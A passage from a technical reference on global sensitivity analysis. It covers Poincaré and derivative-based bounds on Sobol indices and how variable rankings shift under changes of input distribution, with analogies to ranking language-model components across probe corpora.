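Some distributions have no Poincaré constant. Roustant and colleagues give the example of a variable that is uniform on two separate intervals, (0, 1) and (2, 3). A smooth function can equal 0 on the first interval and 1 on the second, rising only between 1 and 2. No inputs occur there, so its DGSM is zero. But its output is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, so its variance is 0.25, and no finite C can make C × 0 that large.

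If a few inputs fall in the gap, the inequality holds again but is very weak. Suppose 1% of the probability is spread evenly between 1 and 2, the rest is divided equally between the two intervals, and the function rises at a constant rate across the gap. The DGSM is then 0.01 and the variance is 0.248, so C must be at least 24.8, compared with 0.91 for a variable that is uniform on (0, 3).

The switch g in the running example has a gap of this kind, because it takes only the values 0 and 1. Differentiating the formula a1 + 3·g·a2 with respect to g gives 3·a2, so the DGSM of g is 9. Replacing g in the formula with 3g² − 2g³, which equals g at 0 and 1 but has zero slope at both points, leaves the output the same on every input that can occur. The total index of g stays at 0.082, but its DGSM falls from 9 to 0. When a variable takes only separate values, the derivative depends on how the formula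 behaves between them, where there are no data. The same concern arises for learned features that a threshold holds at zero on most text.

Any finite sample has gaps between its points. To use the bound, an analyst must therefore assume something about the underlying distribution, such as that it is approximately normal, and take C from that assumption.

### Lower bounds

An upper bound cannot show that a variable is important, so *Sensitivity Analysis and Generalized Chaos Expansions. Lower Bounds for Sobol indices* (Roustant, Gamboa and Iooss, 2019) develops lower bounds that also use derivatives. It writes f as a weighted sum of orthonormal functions, which are uncorrelated and have an average square of 1. The variance that involves X_j is the sum of the squared weights on the functions that depend on x_j. These squares cannot be negative, so summing any subset of them gives a lower bound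 on that variance.

The method uses the eigenfunctions of the Poincaré problem, because their weights can be computed either from values of f or from its derivatives. When all the variables are normal, the simplest version of the bound is

T_j · Var(Y) ≥ σ_j² ( E[∂f/∂x_j] )² + Σ σ_j² σ_i² ( E[∂²f/∂x_j∂x_i] )²

where the sum runs over all the other variables i. An earlier bound by Kucherenko and Song had only the first term, which uses the average signed slope. That term can never exceed the variance of the main effect, so it misses interactions. In the running example, it captures only a hundredth of the variance that involves a2. The mixed derivatives in the second term recover some of the variance due to interactions between pairs of variables.

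One of the paper's examples is x1 + a·x1·x2, with both variables uniform on [−1/2, 1/2]. For a = 4, the variance that involves x1 is 0.194. The main-effect part of the lower bound is only 0.082, but adding the interaction part raises it to 0.190. The upper bound from the DGSM is 0.236.

A lower bound can be zero for an important variable. Roustant and colleagues show this with a function that is V-shaped in each variable. The downward and upward slopes cancel, so the first eigenfunction gives a bound of zero. The second eigenfunction matches the symmetry of the V and recovers 0.328 of the 0.333 main-effect variance when the function's parameter for that variable is zero. An analyst who does not know the shape of the function needs to try more than one eigenfunction.

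The same paper applied the simplest lower bound to a model of an aquatic food chain with 20 inputs, using only 100 runs. Combining lower and upper bounds, it placed the total index of the maximum photosynthesis rate between about 0.85 and 1, and that of the grazers' preference for one type of food between about 0.4 and 1. Both bounds were close to zero for ten other inputs. With so few runs, the estimates could disagree. For the maximum consumption rate, the lower bound calculated from output values had a median above 0.2, while the upper bound calculated from derivatives was close to zero, so at least one estimate was wrong. The paper found that derivatives gave better estimates when the true index was small, and output values when it was large.

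### Poincaré chaos expansions

In this field, writing a function as a weighted sum of orthonormal functions is called a chaos expansion, and an expansion in the eigenfunctions of the Poincaré problem is a Poincaré chaos expansion. It also shows exactly why the upper bound is sometimes loose. For a given variable X_j, let v_n be the part of the output variance that comes from terms containing the nth eigenfunction of x_j, and let λ_n be the corresponding eigenvalue. The eigenvalues increase with n, and C_j = 1/λ_1. Then

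T_j · Var(Y) = v_1 + v_2 + v_3 + …

C_j · ν_j = v_1 + (λ_2/λ_1)·v_2 + (λ_3/λ_1)·v_3 + …

The second sum is never smaller than the first, which proves the bound again. The ratio λ_n/λ_1 is n for a normal variable and n² for a uniform one. Higher eigenfunctions oscillate more, so the DGSM gives extra weight to the parts of f that rise and fall quickly. Representing a steep step takes many high eigenfunctions, which is why its bound is so large. The bound is exact only when f depends on x_j entirely through the first eigenfunction.

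Lüthen and colleagues estimate the weights by sparse regression, which selects a small number of terms to fit either the output values or the derivatives from the available runs. Fitting derivatives works well with this basis because the derivatives of its functions are also orthogonal, and Lüthen and colleagues proved that no other orthonormal basis has a full set of derivatives with this property. One fitted expansion gives estimates of both the lower and upper bounds. In two numerical examples, the versions fitted to derivatives estimated Sobol indices with less bias and variance than the usual polynomial expansion.

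### Weighted inequalities

The standard bound gives every squared slope the same weight, wherever it occurs. A weighted Poincaré inequality multiplies the squared slope by a function w of x_j before averaging:

T_j ≤ C_j(w) · E[ w(X_j) · (∂f/∂x_j)² ] / Var(Y)

Heredia, Joulin and Roustant (2024), in *On one dimensional weighted Poincaré inequalities for global sensitivity analysis*, give two reasons for using weighted Poincaré inequalities. Heavy-tailed distributions, such as the Cauchy, have no ordinary Poincaré constant but may satisfy a weighted inequality. Where an ordinary constant does exist, a suitable weight can still give a tighter bound.

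For an exponential distribution with rate λ, the ordinary constant is 4/λ², so the bound for a linear function is four times the variance. With the weight w(x) = x/λ, the constant is 1, and the bound for f = X equals the variance, 1/λ², because X has mean 1/λ. The weight reduces the contribution of slopes near zero and increases that of slopes in the tail.

Lamboni (2019), in *Integral equalities and inequalities*, proposed a weight that an analyst can calculate directly for any distribution with a continuous, positive density ρ and cumulative distribution function F. The weight is F(1 − F)/ρ², and the constant in the bound is 1/2. For a uniform variable on [0, 1] the weight is x(1 − x), which makes the bound exact for linear functions and removes the 22% excess of the unweighted bound. But for a normal or exponential variable the weight grows so quickly in the tails that the bound for a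 linear function is infinite. Lamboni recommends calculating both bounds and using the smaller one.

Heredia and colleagues choose the weight to suit the function under study. For any suitable increasing or decreasing function, they construct a weight that makes the inequality an equality. The analyst can then estimate the main effect of X_j from data and, if it only rises or only falls, build the weight from it. The bound is tight when the estimated main effect resembles X_j's overall effect on the output. In a flood model, weights clearly improved both the upper and lower bounds. The method helps less with a variable that acts mostly through interactions. In the running example, a2 would be such a variable if the switch were equally likely to multiply it by +3 or −3, because its main effect would then be zero.

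Weights can also improve chaos expansions. In *Gradient-enhanced global sensitivity analysis with Poincaré chaos expansions*, Roustant, Lüthen and colleagues (2025) extended the uniqueness result to weighted inequalities. They also showed that, for a variable with a finite range, a weight that falls to zero at both ends lets the expansion approach a smooth function as quickly as the best polynomial approximation. An expansion with a given number of terms then captures more of the variance, which tightens the lower bounds. On a flood model with several unusual truncated distributions, they obtained accurate Sobol indices from limited data.

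All these results require independent variables, because the third step of the proof applies one constant to X_j whatever values the other variables take. Heredia (2026), in *On weighted Poincaré inequalities for multivariate Liouville distributions*, allows inputs to depend on one another within blocks, as long as the blocks are independent. A multidimensional weighted inequality replaces the one-dimensional one. Heredia tested this on a flood model whose inputs were linked by copulas, functions that describe how variables depend on one another separately from how each is distributed. With Gaussian copulas, the weighted bounds were more accurate than those from the ordinary Poincaré inequality. Each bound applies to a whole block and does not divide the importance among the variables inside it.

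## How a change of input distribution changes the ranking

A variable's total index can change when the input distribution changes from P to Q, even though the function stays the same. For independent variables, the bound C_j·ν_j / Var(Y) contains three quantities that can cause this. C_j depends on how widely the variable varies, ν_j on how steep the function is at the inputs that occur, and Var(Y) on everything that moves the output. A change in how the variables depend on one another can also change the index, but the bound doesn't cover this case because it assumes independence.

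### The spread of a variable

Take f = a1 + 3·a2, where a1 and a2 are independent normal variables with mean 0. Each contributes its squared slope times its variance to the output's variance. Suppose the standard deviations of a1 and a2 are 2 and 0.5 under P, and both are 1 under Q.

| Distribution | Contribution of a1 | Contribution of a2 | Index of a1 | Index of a2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 2.25 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
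| Q | 1 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The ranking reverses, even though the output still changes by 1 for each unit of a1 and by 3 for each unit of a2 on every input. The two variables tie when the standard deviation of a1 is three times that of a2.

The DGSMs (average squared slopes) of a1 and a2 are 1 and 9 under both distributions, so ranking by DGSM puts a2 first under both. This disagrees with the ranking by variance under P. Multiplying the DGSMs by the Poincaré constants, which are 4 and 0.25 under P, gives the contributions in the table.

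The spread of a neuron's activations can change in the same way. If a neuron responds to programming syntax, its activation will barely vary on news stories but will vary widely on a corpus that is half code. The neuron accounts for a larger share of the output variance on the second corpus, even if a unit of its activation has the same effect on both. The ranges that engineers choose for a simulation's parameters matter for the same reason, and *Embedding Model-form Uncertainty in Probabilistic Calibration of Digital Twins for Bridges* (2026) warns that the interpretation of Sobol indices depends critically on them.

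### The slopes that the inputs reach

In the running example, f = a1 + 3·g·a2, the switch g is on with probability p. The total index of a1 is 1/(1 + 9p) and that of a2 is 9p/(1 + 9p), so the two are equal at p = 1/9.

| p | Total index of a1 | Total index of a2 | Total index of g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.917 | 0.083 | 0.082 |
| 1/9 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.444 |
| 0.5 | 0.182 | 0.818 | 0.409 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0 |

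The variable a2 has the same standard normal distribution in every row. Its index rises because a larger p makes the steep slope more common. Its DGSM, 9p, rises from 0.09 to 4.5 as p goes from 0.01 to 0.5.

The ranking by first-order indices reverses at a higher p than the ranking by total indices. The main effect of a2 has variance 9p², so a2 overtakes a1 on first-order indices only when p reaches 1/3. At p = 0.2, a1 still ranks first by first-order indices, although a2 already ranks first by total indices.

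The index of g rises to a peak of about 0.52 near p = 0.24, then falls to zero at p = 1, where the switch never changes. If every sentence in a probe corpus contains a repeated name, then p = 1, and a component that only detects repeated names would have an index of zero, even though a2 would have no effect without it.

Slopes can also change without a switch if the function is curved. Let f = 2·a1 + a2², where both variables are normal with standard deviation 1 and a1 has mean 0. If a2 also has mean 0, a1 contributes 4 to the variance of f and a2 contributes 2, so their indices are 0.67 and 0.33. If the mean of a2 moves to 1, a2 contributes 6 and the indices become 0.40 for a1 and 0.60 for a2. The spread of a2 is the same, but its values now fall mostly on a steeper part of the curve.

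Some changes in the inputs can't affect the ranking this way. In *Impact of input forcings variability on the global sensitivity analysis*, Radišić, Lauvernet and Vidard (2024) consider a simulation whose output depends on soil parameters and rainfall, and compute the parameters' indices separately for each rain event. If the output is the sum of a function of the soil and a function of the rain, changing the rain event shifts every output by the same constant. This doesn't affect any variance, so the parameters' indices stay the same. The indices can differ between rain events only if soil and rain interact.

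The switch g in the running example interacts with a2. The indices of a1 and a2 are 1 and 0 when g is fixed at 0, and 0.1 and 0.9 when g is fixed at 1. For a language model, the effect of a text property on the ranking therefore depends on whether the property merely shifts the chosen output or changes how strongly that output responds to particular components.

### The variance of the rest of the output

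When p goes from 0.01 to 0.5 in the running example, the index of a1 falls from 0.917 to 0.182 because the total variance rises from 1.09 to 5.5. The distribution of a1, its slope of 1 on every input, and its contribution of 1 to the output variance all stay the same.

Dividing by a larger variance doesn't change the order of the variables, but it can push a variable's index below a fixed threshold. An analyst who keeps every variable with an index above 0.2 would keep a1 at p = 0.01 and discard it at p = 0.5.

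Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty*, separate changes in the size of the indices from changes in their relative importance. To measure relative importance, they divide each total index by the sum of all the total indices. This cancels Var(Y), but the normalised index of a1 still falls from 0.85 to 0.13 because the sum includes the growing contributions of a2 and g. To see that the effect of a1 is the same in both cases, an analyst needs its contribution before any division. Researchers who want component scores to be comparable across corpora therefore have a reason to report the average squared change in Y as well as the normalised score.

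### Dependence between variables

When variables depend on one another, a variable's total index is still the relative error of the best prediction of Y from the other variables. A variable that can be predicted closely from the others therefore has a small index, no matter how steeply the output responds to it.

Hart and Gremaud illustrate this with f = 1.5·X1 + 1.25·X2 + X3, where all three variables are standard normal and every pair has the same correlation. The indices are 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21 with no correlation, and 0.16, 0.11 and 0.07 at a correlation of 0.5. The order and proportions stay the same because each variable becomes equally easy to predict from the other two.

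Unequal correlations can change how the variables of the same function rank. If X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.9 and X3 is independent of both, the indices become 0.05, 0.04 and 0.12. X3 moves from last to first, although each variable on its own is still standard normal and the slopes are unchanged.

Two attention heads that copy the same name would behave like X1 and X2. On sentences from a single template, their activations might match almost perfectly, so either head could replace the other and both would have small indices. On more varied text, their activations might sometimes differ, and their indices could rise.

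### One function under three distributions

Borgonovo, Morris and Plischke (2017), in *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions*, studied what happens when an analyst has several plausible input distributions and no way to choose between them. One of their examples is the Ishigami function, a standard test case in sensitivity analysis:

f = sin(x1)·(1 + 0.1·x3⁴) + 7·sin²(x2)

The function's variance was decomposed under three input distributions, with the variables independent in each. A variable's total index is its main effect plus any interactions it takes part in, and the only interaction here is between x1 and x3.

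| Distribution of each variable | Output variance | x1 | x2 | x3 | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [−π, π] | 13.84 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.24 | x1, x2, x3 |
| Standard normal | 7.05 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.06 | x2, x1, x3 |
| Uniform on [0, π] | 10.32 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.33 | x2, x3, x1 |

The three distributions give three different rankings. x1 is first under one distribution and last under another, and none of the distributions is an unusual choice.

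The index of x2 nearly doubles between the first two rows, but its contribution to the variance hardly changes (6.13, 5.90 and 6.12 in the three rows). The index changes almost entirely because of the other two variables.

Under the normal distribution, large values of x3 are rare, and x3⁴ averages 3 instead of 19.5. The factor that multiplies sin(x1) then averages 1.3 instead of 2.9, so the output responds much less to x1. x1's contribution, including the interaction, falls from 7.72 to 1.14.

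Restricting the variables to [0, π] reduces the contribution of x1, because sin(x1) is never negative on this range and varies much less. It also gives x3 a main effect. On the full range, raising x3⁴ increases the output when sin(x1) is positive and decreases it equally when sin(x1) is negative, so the average effect is zero. On [0, π] there are no negative values to cancel the positive ones, and the main effect of x3 accounts for 26% of the variance.

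Borgonovo and colleagues call a variable robustly the most important if its lowest first-order index across the distributions exceeds every other variable's highest. x2 passes this test, since its first-order index is at least 0.44 and no other variable's exceeds 0.31. They also call x3 robustly the least important, but this contradicts their own results, in which x3 has a higher first-order index (0.26) than x1 (0.08) on [0, π]. If the test used total indices, no variable would pass, because x1 has a higher total index than x2 on [−π, π].

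### Pooling several distributions

An analyst who can't choose between distributions may combine them, giving distribution m a weight w_m. A probe corpus that draws on news, code and dialogue is a mixture of this kind. The variance of the output then has two parts:

Var(Y) = Σ w_m·Var_m(Y) + Σ w_m·( E_m[Y] − E[Y] )²

where E_m and Var_m are the mean and variance under distribution m. The first sum is the average variance within the distributions, and the second is the variance of their means. With equal weights on the three Ishigami distributions, the total of 11.44 consists of 10.41 within them and 1.03 between their means, which are 3.50, 3.03 and 5.38.

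A component can be important in a pooled corpus even if it has no importance in any single domain, because its mean can differ between domains. Suppose Y = a + b, where a has variance 1 and the same distribution everywhere, while b is always 0 in prose and always 4 in code. Within either domain b never varies, so its index is 0. In a corpus that is half prose and half code, b has a variance of 4 and its index is 0.8. A researcher might then take b for the main part of the mechanism behind Y, although it only distinguishes code from prose and would be constant in a product that handles only code.

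Averaging the results from separate domains has the opposite effect. The average index of b over prose and code is 0, even though b accounts for most of the difference between them. In *Global Sensitivity Analysis with Mixtures*, Borgonovo, Li and colleagues (2021) also criticize averaged indices for omitting the variance between means. The pooled index and the average are both correct, but they measure different things. Researchers who also report scores for each domain let readers see which one applies to them.

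Even when indices are computed separately for each domain, the method of averaging them matters. Radišić and colleagues weight each index by the variance of the output under the conditions where it was computed. If a component has an index of 0.9 in a domain where Y has variance 1, and 0.1 in a domain where Y has variance 9, the plain average is 0.5 but the weighted average is 0.18. Pooling the domains into one corpus also gives more influence to those where the output varies more, even if each domain supplies the same number of inputs.

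Pooling also makes variables dependent, even if they are independent in every domain. In the Ishigami mixture, each variable averages π/2 under the uniform distribution on [0, π] and 0 under the other two. An input with a high x1 is therefore more likely to have come from the one on [0, π], so its x2 and x3 are more likely to be high too. Borgonovo, Li and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.24 between each pair. If the means were equal in all three distributions, the correlation would be zero, but the variables could still be dependent. For example, if all the activations were small in one domain and varied widely in another, a large value of one in the pooled data would make large values of the others more likely.

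Because of this dependence, the ordinary Sobol decomposition does not apply to a pooled corpus. Borgonovo, Li and colleagues used a generalised version that adds a covariance term to each variable's share. For the Ishigami mixture, it gave total indices of 0.40 for x1, 0.54 for x2 and 0.23 for x3. This ranking matches the one under the normal distribution but not the ranking under either uniform distribution. The covariance terms were small, about 0.01 for each variable and for the interaction, but they could be much larger in a corpus whose domains differ more.

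### What a change of distribution leaves intact

The direction of an effect is more stable than its size. Borgonovo and colleagues show that if raising any variable never lowers the output, then under any distribution with independent variables, the average output given X_j never falls as X_j rises. Changing the distribution can still make this curve steeper or flatter and move X_j up or down the ranking.

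If, under even one distribution with independent variables, the average output rises and then falls as X_j increases, the function itself must rise with X_j in some places and fall in others. But an average that only rises does not prove that the function always does, because the inputs where it falls may be absent from the sample or outweighed in the average.

Borgonovo, Li and colleagues point out that the guarantee no longer holds when the inputs are dependent. Take Y = X1 + 2·X2, which increases in both variables, and let both be standard normal with a correlation of −0.8. When X1 rises by 1, X2 falls by 0.8 on average, so the average output falls by 0.6. An analyst who plotted Y against X1 would conclude that X1 lowers the output, although raising X1 alone always increases it. Patching avoids this particular mistake because it changes one activation while holding the other inputs to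 the computation fixed.

Borgonovo and colleagues also define a core, a set of distributions under which a function has the same decomposition, with the same average output, main effects and interaction functions. If the function is a sum of products of one-variable terms, two distributions with independent variables belong to the same core when each one-variable term has the same mean under both. In some models of system reliability, for example, each term is the probability that one part fails, so the decomposition depends only on the average of each probability.

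The Ishigami function also has this form. Narrowing the range of x2 from [−π, π] to [−π/2, π/2] leaves its decomposition unchanged, because sin²(x2) takes the same values with the same frequencies over both ranges. In the running example, however, changing p changes the mean of g, so each value of p belongs to a different core.

Two distributions in the same core give the same decomposition, but they can still give different indices and so rank the variables differently. In the example f = a1 + 3·a2, both variables have mean 0 under P and under Q, so the two distributions are in the same core and the main effects are a1 and 3·a2 under each. The indices of a1 and a2 nevertheless change from 0.64 and 0.36 to 0.10 and 0.90, because the variances of the main effects depend on the spread of a1 and a2.

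### Rankings in environmental models

How often rankings change depends on the model and on how much the distribution changes. Borgonovo and colleagues tested DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy, with eight uncertain inputs and 19 distributions. The distributions had the same means, but their standard deviations ranged from 50% below Nordhaus's original values to 20% above them. The output was the change in atmospheric temperature by 2100.

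Climate sensitivity, which measures how much the planet warms in response to greenhouse gases, ranked first under all 19 distributions. The three least important inputs also kept their ranks. The order in between was less stable. The cost of a technology that could replace fossil fuels ranked second under 16 distributions, third under two and fourth under one.

This was a fairly mild test. The first-order indices summed to between 0.92 and 0.96, so the inputs interacted little, and climate sensitivity ranked first by a very large margin. Its first-order index ranged from 0.70 to 0.86 in the later analysis by Borgonovo, Li and colleagues. The ranking could have been much less stable if the indices had been closer together, or if the change of distribution had also moved the means.

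Paleari and Confalonieri (2016), in *Sensitivity analysis of a sensitivity analysis*, found more frequent reversals at the top of the ranking. They studied WARM, a model of rice growth, and generated many alternative parameter distributions to imitate the differences that arise when analysts take values from different publications. They computed Sobol indices for each alternative, and the two most important parameters swapped places in 22% of cases. The parameters whose distributions most influenced the results were mainly those with non-linear effects or interactions, as one would expect if most of the change came from the slopes.

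The rainfall study by Radišić and colleagues is closer to a change of probe corpus, because it varies the conditions under which the model runs but not the parameters' distributions. Their model, PESHMELBA, simulates how water and pesticides move through small farmed catchments. They used 192 measured six-hour summer rain events, each with about 15 to 75 mm of rain. For each event, they fitted an approximation to the model and computed the total indices of six soil parameters. The output was the distance between the simulated soil moisture at different depths and a fixed observed profile.

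The amount of water that the deep soil layer holds when saturated ranked first most often, and its total index ranged from 0.20 to 0.80 across the events. The same parameter for the intermediate layer ranked first in a substantial minority of events, and its index ranged from 0.05 to 0.45. Radišić and colleagues attribute the pattern to heavy rain saturating the soil to a greater depth, which makes the capacity of the deep layer matter more.

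The deep-layer parameter ranked first in every event with more than 50 mm of rain. Below 50 mm, events with similar totals could produce different rankings, so rainfall alone did not predict which parameter ranked first. A physical explanation that was correct in general therefore left the ranking uncertain for many individual events.

The parameters an analyst could ignore also varied between events. The saturation capacity of the surface layer had an index close to zero in some events but a noticeable effect in others, so someone who analysed only an event where the index was close to zero might have wrongly discarded it. Only one of the six parameters, which helps describe how the deep layer retains water, had virtually no influence in any of the 192 events.

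## How far a ranking can move: bounds and worst cases

If a researcher knows how much more or less common each input can become, a large enough lead guarantees that one variable stays ranked above another. If the researcher doesn't know this, a method by Hart and Gremaud can use existing model runs to search for the small changes in distribution that alter the indices most.

### A guarantee from the density ratio

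Let M be the largest density ratio of Q to P, and let M′ be the largest density ratio of P to Q. If M = 5 and M′ = 2, switching from P to Q makes no input more than five times as common or less than half as common.

The guarantee below is this reference's own short derivation. It starts from the result by Hart and Gremaud that the total index is the relative error of the best prediction of Y without X_j. Multiplying the index by Var(Y) gives the unnormalised total index, U_j, which is the smallest mean squared error that any function g of the other variables can reach:

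U_j(P) = min over g of E_P[ ( Y − g(X_~j) )² ]

1. Take the function g that predicts best under P. Its squared error is never negative, so moving from P to Q multiplies the average by at most M.
2. The best predictor under Q does at least as well on Q as this g. Therefore U_j(Q) ≤ M · U_j(P).
3. Exchanging P and Q gives U_j(P) ≤ M′ · U_j(Q), so U_j(Q) is at least U_j(P)/M′.
4. The variance of Y is also a smallest mean squared error, with g restricted to constants. It too grows by at most M and shrinks by at most M′.

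Since T_j is U_j divided by Var(Y), the worst case for the index combines a rise in one with a fall in the other:

T_j(P) / (M·M′) ≤ T_j(Q) ≤ M·M′ · T_j(P)

The order of the variables depends only on U_j, because they all share the same Var(Y). At worst, U_i falls by a factor of M′ while U_j rises by a factor of M. Variable i therefore stays ahead of j if

T_i(P) / T_j(P) > M·M′

The variables need not be independent under either distribution. The first step is a standard tool in research on covariate shift, which studies predictors trained on one input distribution and used on another. For example, *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (2022) uses the density ratio to bound how much a function's mean square can differ between the two distributions. *A Variational Formula for Infinity-Rényi Divergence with Applications to Information Leakage* (2022) shows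 that M is the largest factor by which the mean of a non-negative function can grow, so a tighter bound would require knowing something about the function.

### The guarantee in the running example

In f = a1 + 3·g·a2, the input distributions P and Q differ only in p, the probability that the switch g is on. Moving from P to Q makes inputs with the switch on p_Q/p_P times as likely, and inputs with it off (1 − p_Q)/(1 − p_P) times as likely. At p = 0.01, the total index of a1 is 11.1 times that of a2.

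| p under Q | M | M′ | M·M′ | Order guaranteed? | Actual ratio of a1's index to a2's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 1.04 | 5.2 | Yes | 2.2 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 1.10 | 11.0 | Yes, just | 1.1 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 1.98 | 99 | No | 0.22 |

The guarantee holds up to p = 0.101, and the variables tie at p = 0.111. The two values are close because the shift is nearly the worst possible for this function. The variable a2 has influence only on inputs that become more common, so U_2 grows by the full factor M. The gap comes only from a1, whose contribution stays at 1 although the guarantee allows it to fall by M′.

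Changing the function slightly to (1 − g)·a1 + 3·g·a2, so that a1 acts only when the switch is off, removes the slack in the bound. The lead of a1 over a2 then falls from 11 at p = 0.01 to 2.1 at p = 0.05, a drop by a factor of exactly M·M′. No smaller factor could therefore bound the change for every function.

The guarantee can also be far too conservative, because it ignores the direction of the change. If p falls from 0.01 to 0.0005, M·M′ is 20 and the order is not guaranteed, yet a1's lead grows from 11 to 222.

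### Ablation, patching and activations

Steps 1 and 3 work for any score that averages a nonnegative quantity, such as the DGSM or the average absolute effect of zero ablation. Each of these scores grows by at most a factor of M and shrinks by at most a factor of M′. A signed average has no such limit. Suppose a component raises Y by 2 on half the inputs and lowers it by 2 on the rest, for an average of 0. If the share of inputs on which it raises Y grows to 60%, the average becomes 0.4, although M is only 1.2.

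Guaranteeing a ranking takes a larger lead when patching uses randomly drawn donors, because each patch draws two inputs. If each input can be M times likelier under Q, the pair can be M² times likelier, and the factor for the ranking becomes (M·M′)². The logarithm of M is the Rényi divergence of order infinity, and *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) proves that this divergence adds up over independent draws. The squared factor matters for a component that has an effect only when both the input and the donor contain a repeated name. The factor is about 27 when p changes from 0.01 to 0.05, well above a1's lead of 11.1.

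The factor does not need to be squared if the donors stay fixed while the input corpus changes, or if the activations are independent, as they are in the running example. In the independent case, redrawing one activation gives twice U_j, and the derivation above applies directly.

The density ratio is never larger for activations than for the texts that produce them, and it may be much smaller. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that passing two distributions through the same process never increases the divergence between them, and a network is such a process. Two corpora with no sentence in common have an infinite ratio as texts, but if they differ only in details that don't affect the network's activations, those activations can have the same distribution.

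To use this smaller ratio, a researcher must compare the joint distribution of all the variables Y depends on. Comparing one component at a time is not enough. In the running example, the density ratio of a2 alone is always 1, yet a2's index rises steeply with p.

### What happens to the Poincaré constant

A similar rule covers the Poincaré constant, which appears in the upper bound C_j·ν_j / Var(Y) on the total index. Roustant and colleagues state it as the bounded perturbation principle. Multiply the density of X_j by e^ψ(x), where ψ is a bounded function, and rescale the result so that the total probability is 1. Then

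C_j(new) ≤ e^(sup ψ − inf ψ) · C_j(old)

The exponential is the largest density ratio divided by the smallest. For X_j alone, the factor is M_j·M_j′, where M_j is the largest ratio of Q's density to P's and M_j′ is the largest ratio of P's density to Q's. The proof starts with the variance of any smooth function of X_j under Q, which is at most M_j times its variance under the old distribution, P. The variance under P is at most C_j(P) times the average squared slope under P, and that average is at most M_j′ times the average squared slope under Q.

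The lemma is useful when a variable has an irregular distribution that resembles a standard one. In an earlier example, 1% of the probability was between 1 and 2 and the rest was divided equally between (0, 1) and (2, 3). A test function showed that the constant for this distribution was at least 24.8. Compared with a uniform variable on (0, 3), the density is 1.485 times as high on the outer intervals and 0.03 times as high on the middle one, so the lemma's factor is 1.485/0.03 = 49.5. The uniform variable's constant is 0.91, so the example's constant is at most about 45. The factor grows without limit as the probability in the middle interval approaches zero.

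Using the lemma to bound an index in deployment is wasteful, however. Between P and Q, C_j can grow by M_j·M_j′, ν_j can grow by M, and Var(Y) can shrink by M′. Together these give

T_j(Q) ≤ (M_j·M_j′) · (M·M′) · C_j(P)·ν_j(P) / Var_P(Y)

The direct guarantee gives T_j(Q) ≤ M·M′ · T_j(P), and T_j(P) is at most the corpus bound, so the first bracket is unnecessary. That bracket equals M·M′ if the whole change is in X_j. With M·M′ = 5.2 and a corpus bound of 0.02, the direct route limits the deployment index to 0.10, and the route through the lemma limits it to 0.54. An analyst could treat the variable as minor only by using the direct route. The two routes agree when the distribution of X_j stays the same, as it does for a2 in the running example. For a2 at p = 0.05, both give a bound of 0.43, and the true index is 0.31.

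The direct route also allows the variables to depend on one another under Q. The Poincaré bound has to hold only on the corpus.

### Changes with no largest ratio

For many common changes, M or M′ is infinite. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues point out in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) that if a variable is normal under both distributions, the ratios can be bounded in both directions only if the distributions are identical, because the ratio of two different normal densities goes to zero or infinity in the tails. So the guarantee doesn't cover any of the changes in spread in the previous section's example, f = a1 + 3·a2.

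A weaker condition still gives a bound. *Optimally tackling covariate shift* also considers pairs of distributions for which the average squared density ratio, taken under P, is at most some number V². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the unnormalised index:

U_j(Q) ≤ V · √( E_P[e⁴] )

where e is the error of the best predictor under P. Take the earlier function f = 2·a1 + a2², and let the mean of a2 move from 0 to 1. For a shift of one standard deviation, V² is 2.72. The error without a2 is a2² − 1, whose fourth power averages 60 on the corpus, so U_2 under Q is at most 12.8. Its true value is 6, up from 2 on the corpus. The bound is loose, and the fourth power makes it harder to estimate, because a few large errors can dominate the average.

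*Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much existing work assumes either a bounded density ratio or exact knowledge of an unbounded one. According to *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025), training a predictor may not even require the ratio when it is bounded, because the error of a predictor fitted only to source data can shrink at the same rate on the target as on the source. However, the order of two components depends on the constant factor, which the rate does not determine.

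### Searching for the worst small change

A bound has to hold for every function, including ones much less stable than the one under study. Hart and Gremaud instead look for the change in distribution that most affects the indices of that specific function. Their method doesn't require a list of alternative distributions or further runs of the model.

1. The analyst computes the total indices under the assumed density and keeps all the runs.
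2. A regression tree, fitted to predict the output, divides the input space into boxes with at least 50 samples each. It makes smaller boxes where the output varies more.
3. For each box, the analyst estimates the derivative of T_k with respect to the density there, that is, how fast the index would change if inputs in that box became slightly more common.
4. The worst local perturbation raises the density in every box with a positive derivative and lowers it in every box with a negative one. The permitted amount is the lowest density found in the box, which keeps the new density from becoming negative.
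5. The analyst multiplies this perturbation by a number δ between −1 and 1, rescales the density, and reweights the existing runs to obtain all the indices under it. Negative values of δ push the index the other way.
6. The analyst accepts the result only if the estimates remain precise enough. Hart and Gremaud estimate the standard deviation of each index by recomputing it on 50 random halves of the data. Relative to the size of the index, it may grow to at most 1.5 times its original value for any variable.

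The analyst repeats steps 3 to 6 for each variable, and again for the normalised indices, which measure relative importance. Hart and Gremaud suggest plotting the accepted result with the largest total change in the indices and the one with the largest total change in the normalised indices.

The derivative in step 3 has two parts because a change in density affects both U_k and Var(Y). In the running example, the index of a2 is 9p/(1 + 9p), so its derivative with respect to p is 9/(1 + 9p)², or 7.6 at p = 0.01. A straight line from that point with this slope gives an index of 0.39 at p = 0.05, where the true value is 0.31, and 3.8 at p = 0.5, which is impossible. Hart and Gremaud use the derivatives only to choose the direction and recompute the indices by reweighting.

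The precision requirement keeps the changes small. Before rescaling, the new density lies between 1 − δ and 1 + δ times the old one, so M·M′ is at most (1 + δ)/(1 − δ) for a positive δ. In a test with a ten-variable function, the largest acceptable δ was 0.33, which makes this bound about 2. The same δ in the running example would raise p from 0.01 to about 0.02 at most, so a1 would stay far ahead. That order is robust to a change of this size but can still reverse in a deployment where p is 0.5.

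### Examples and how to read them

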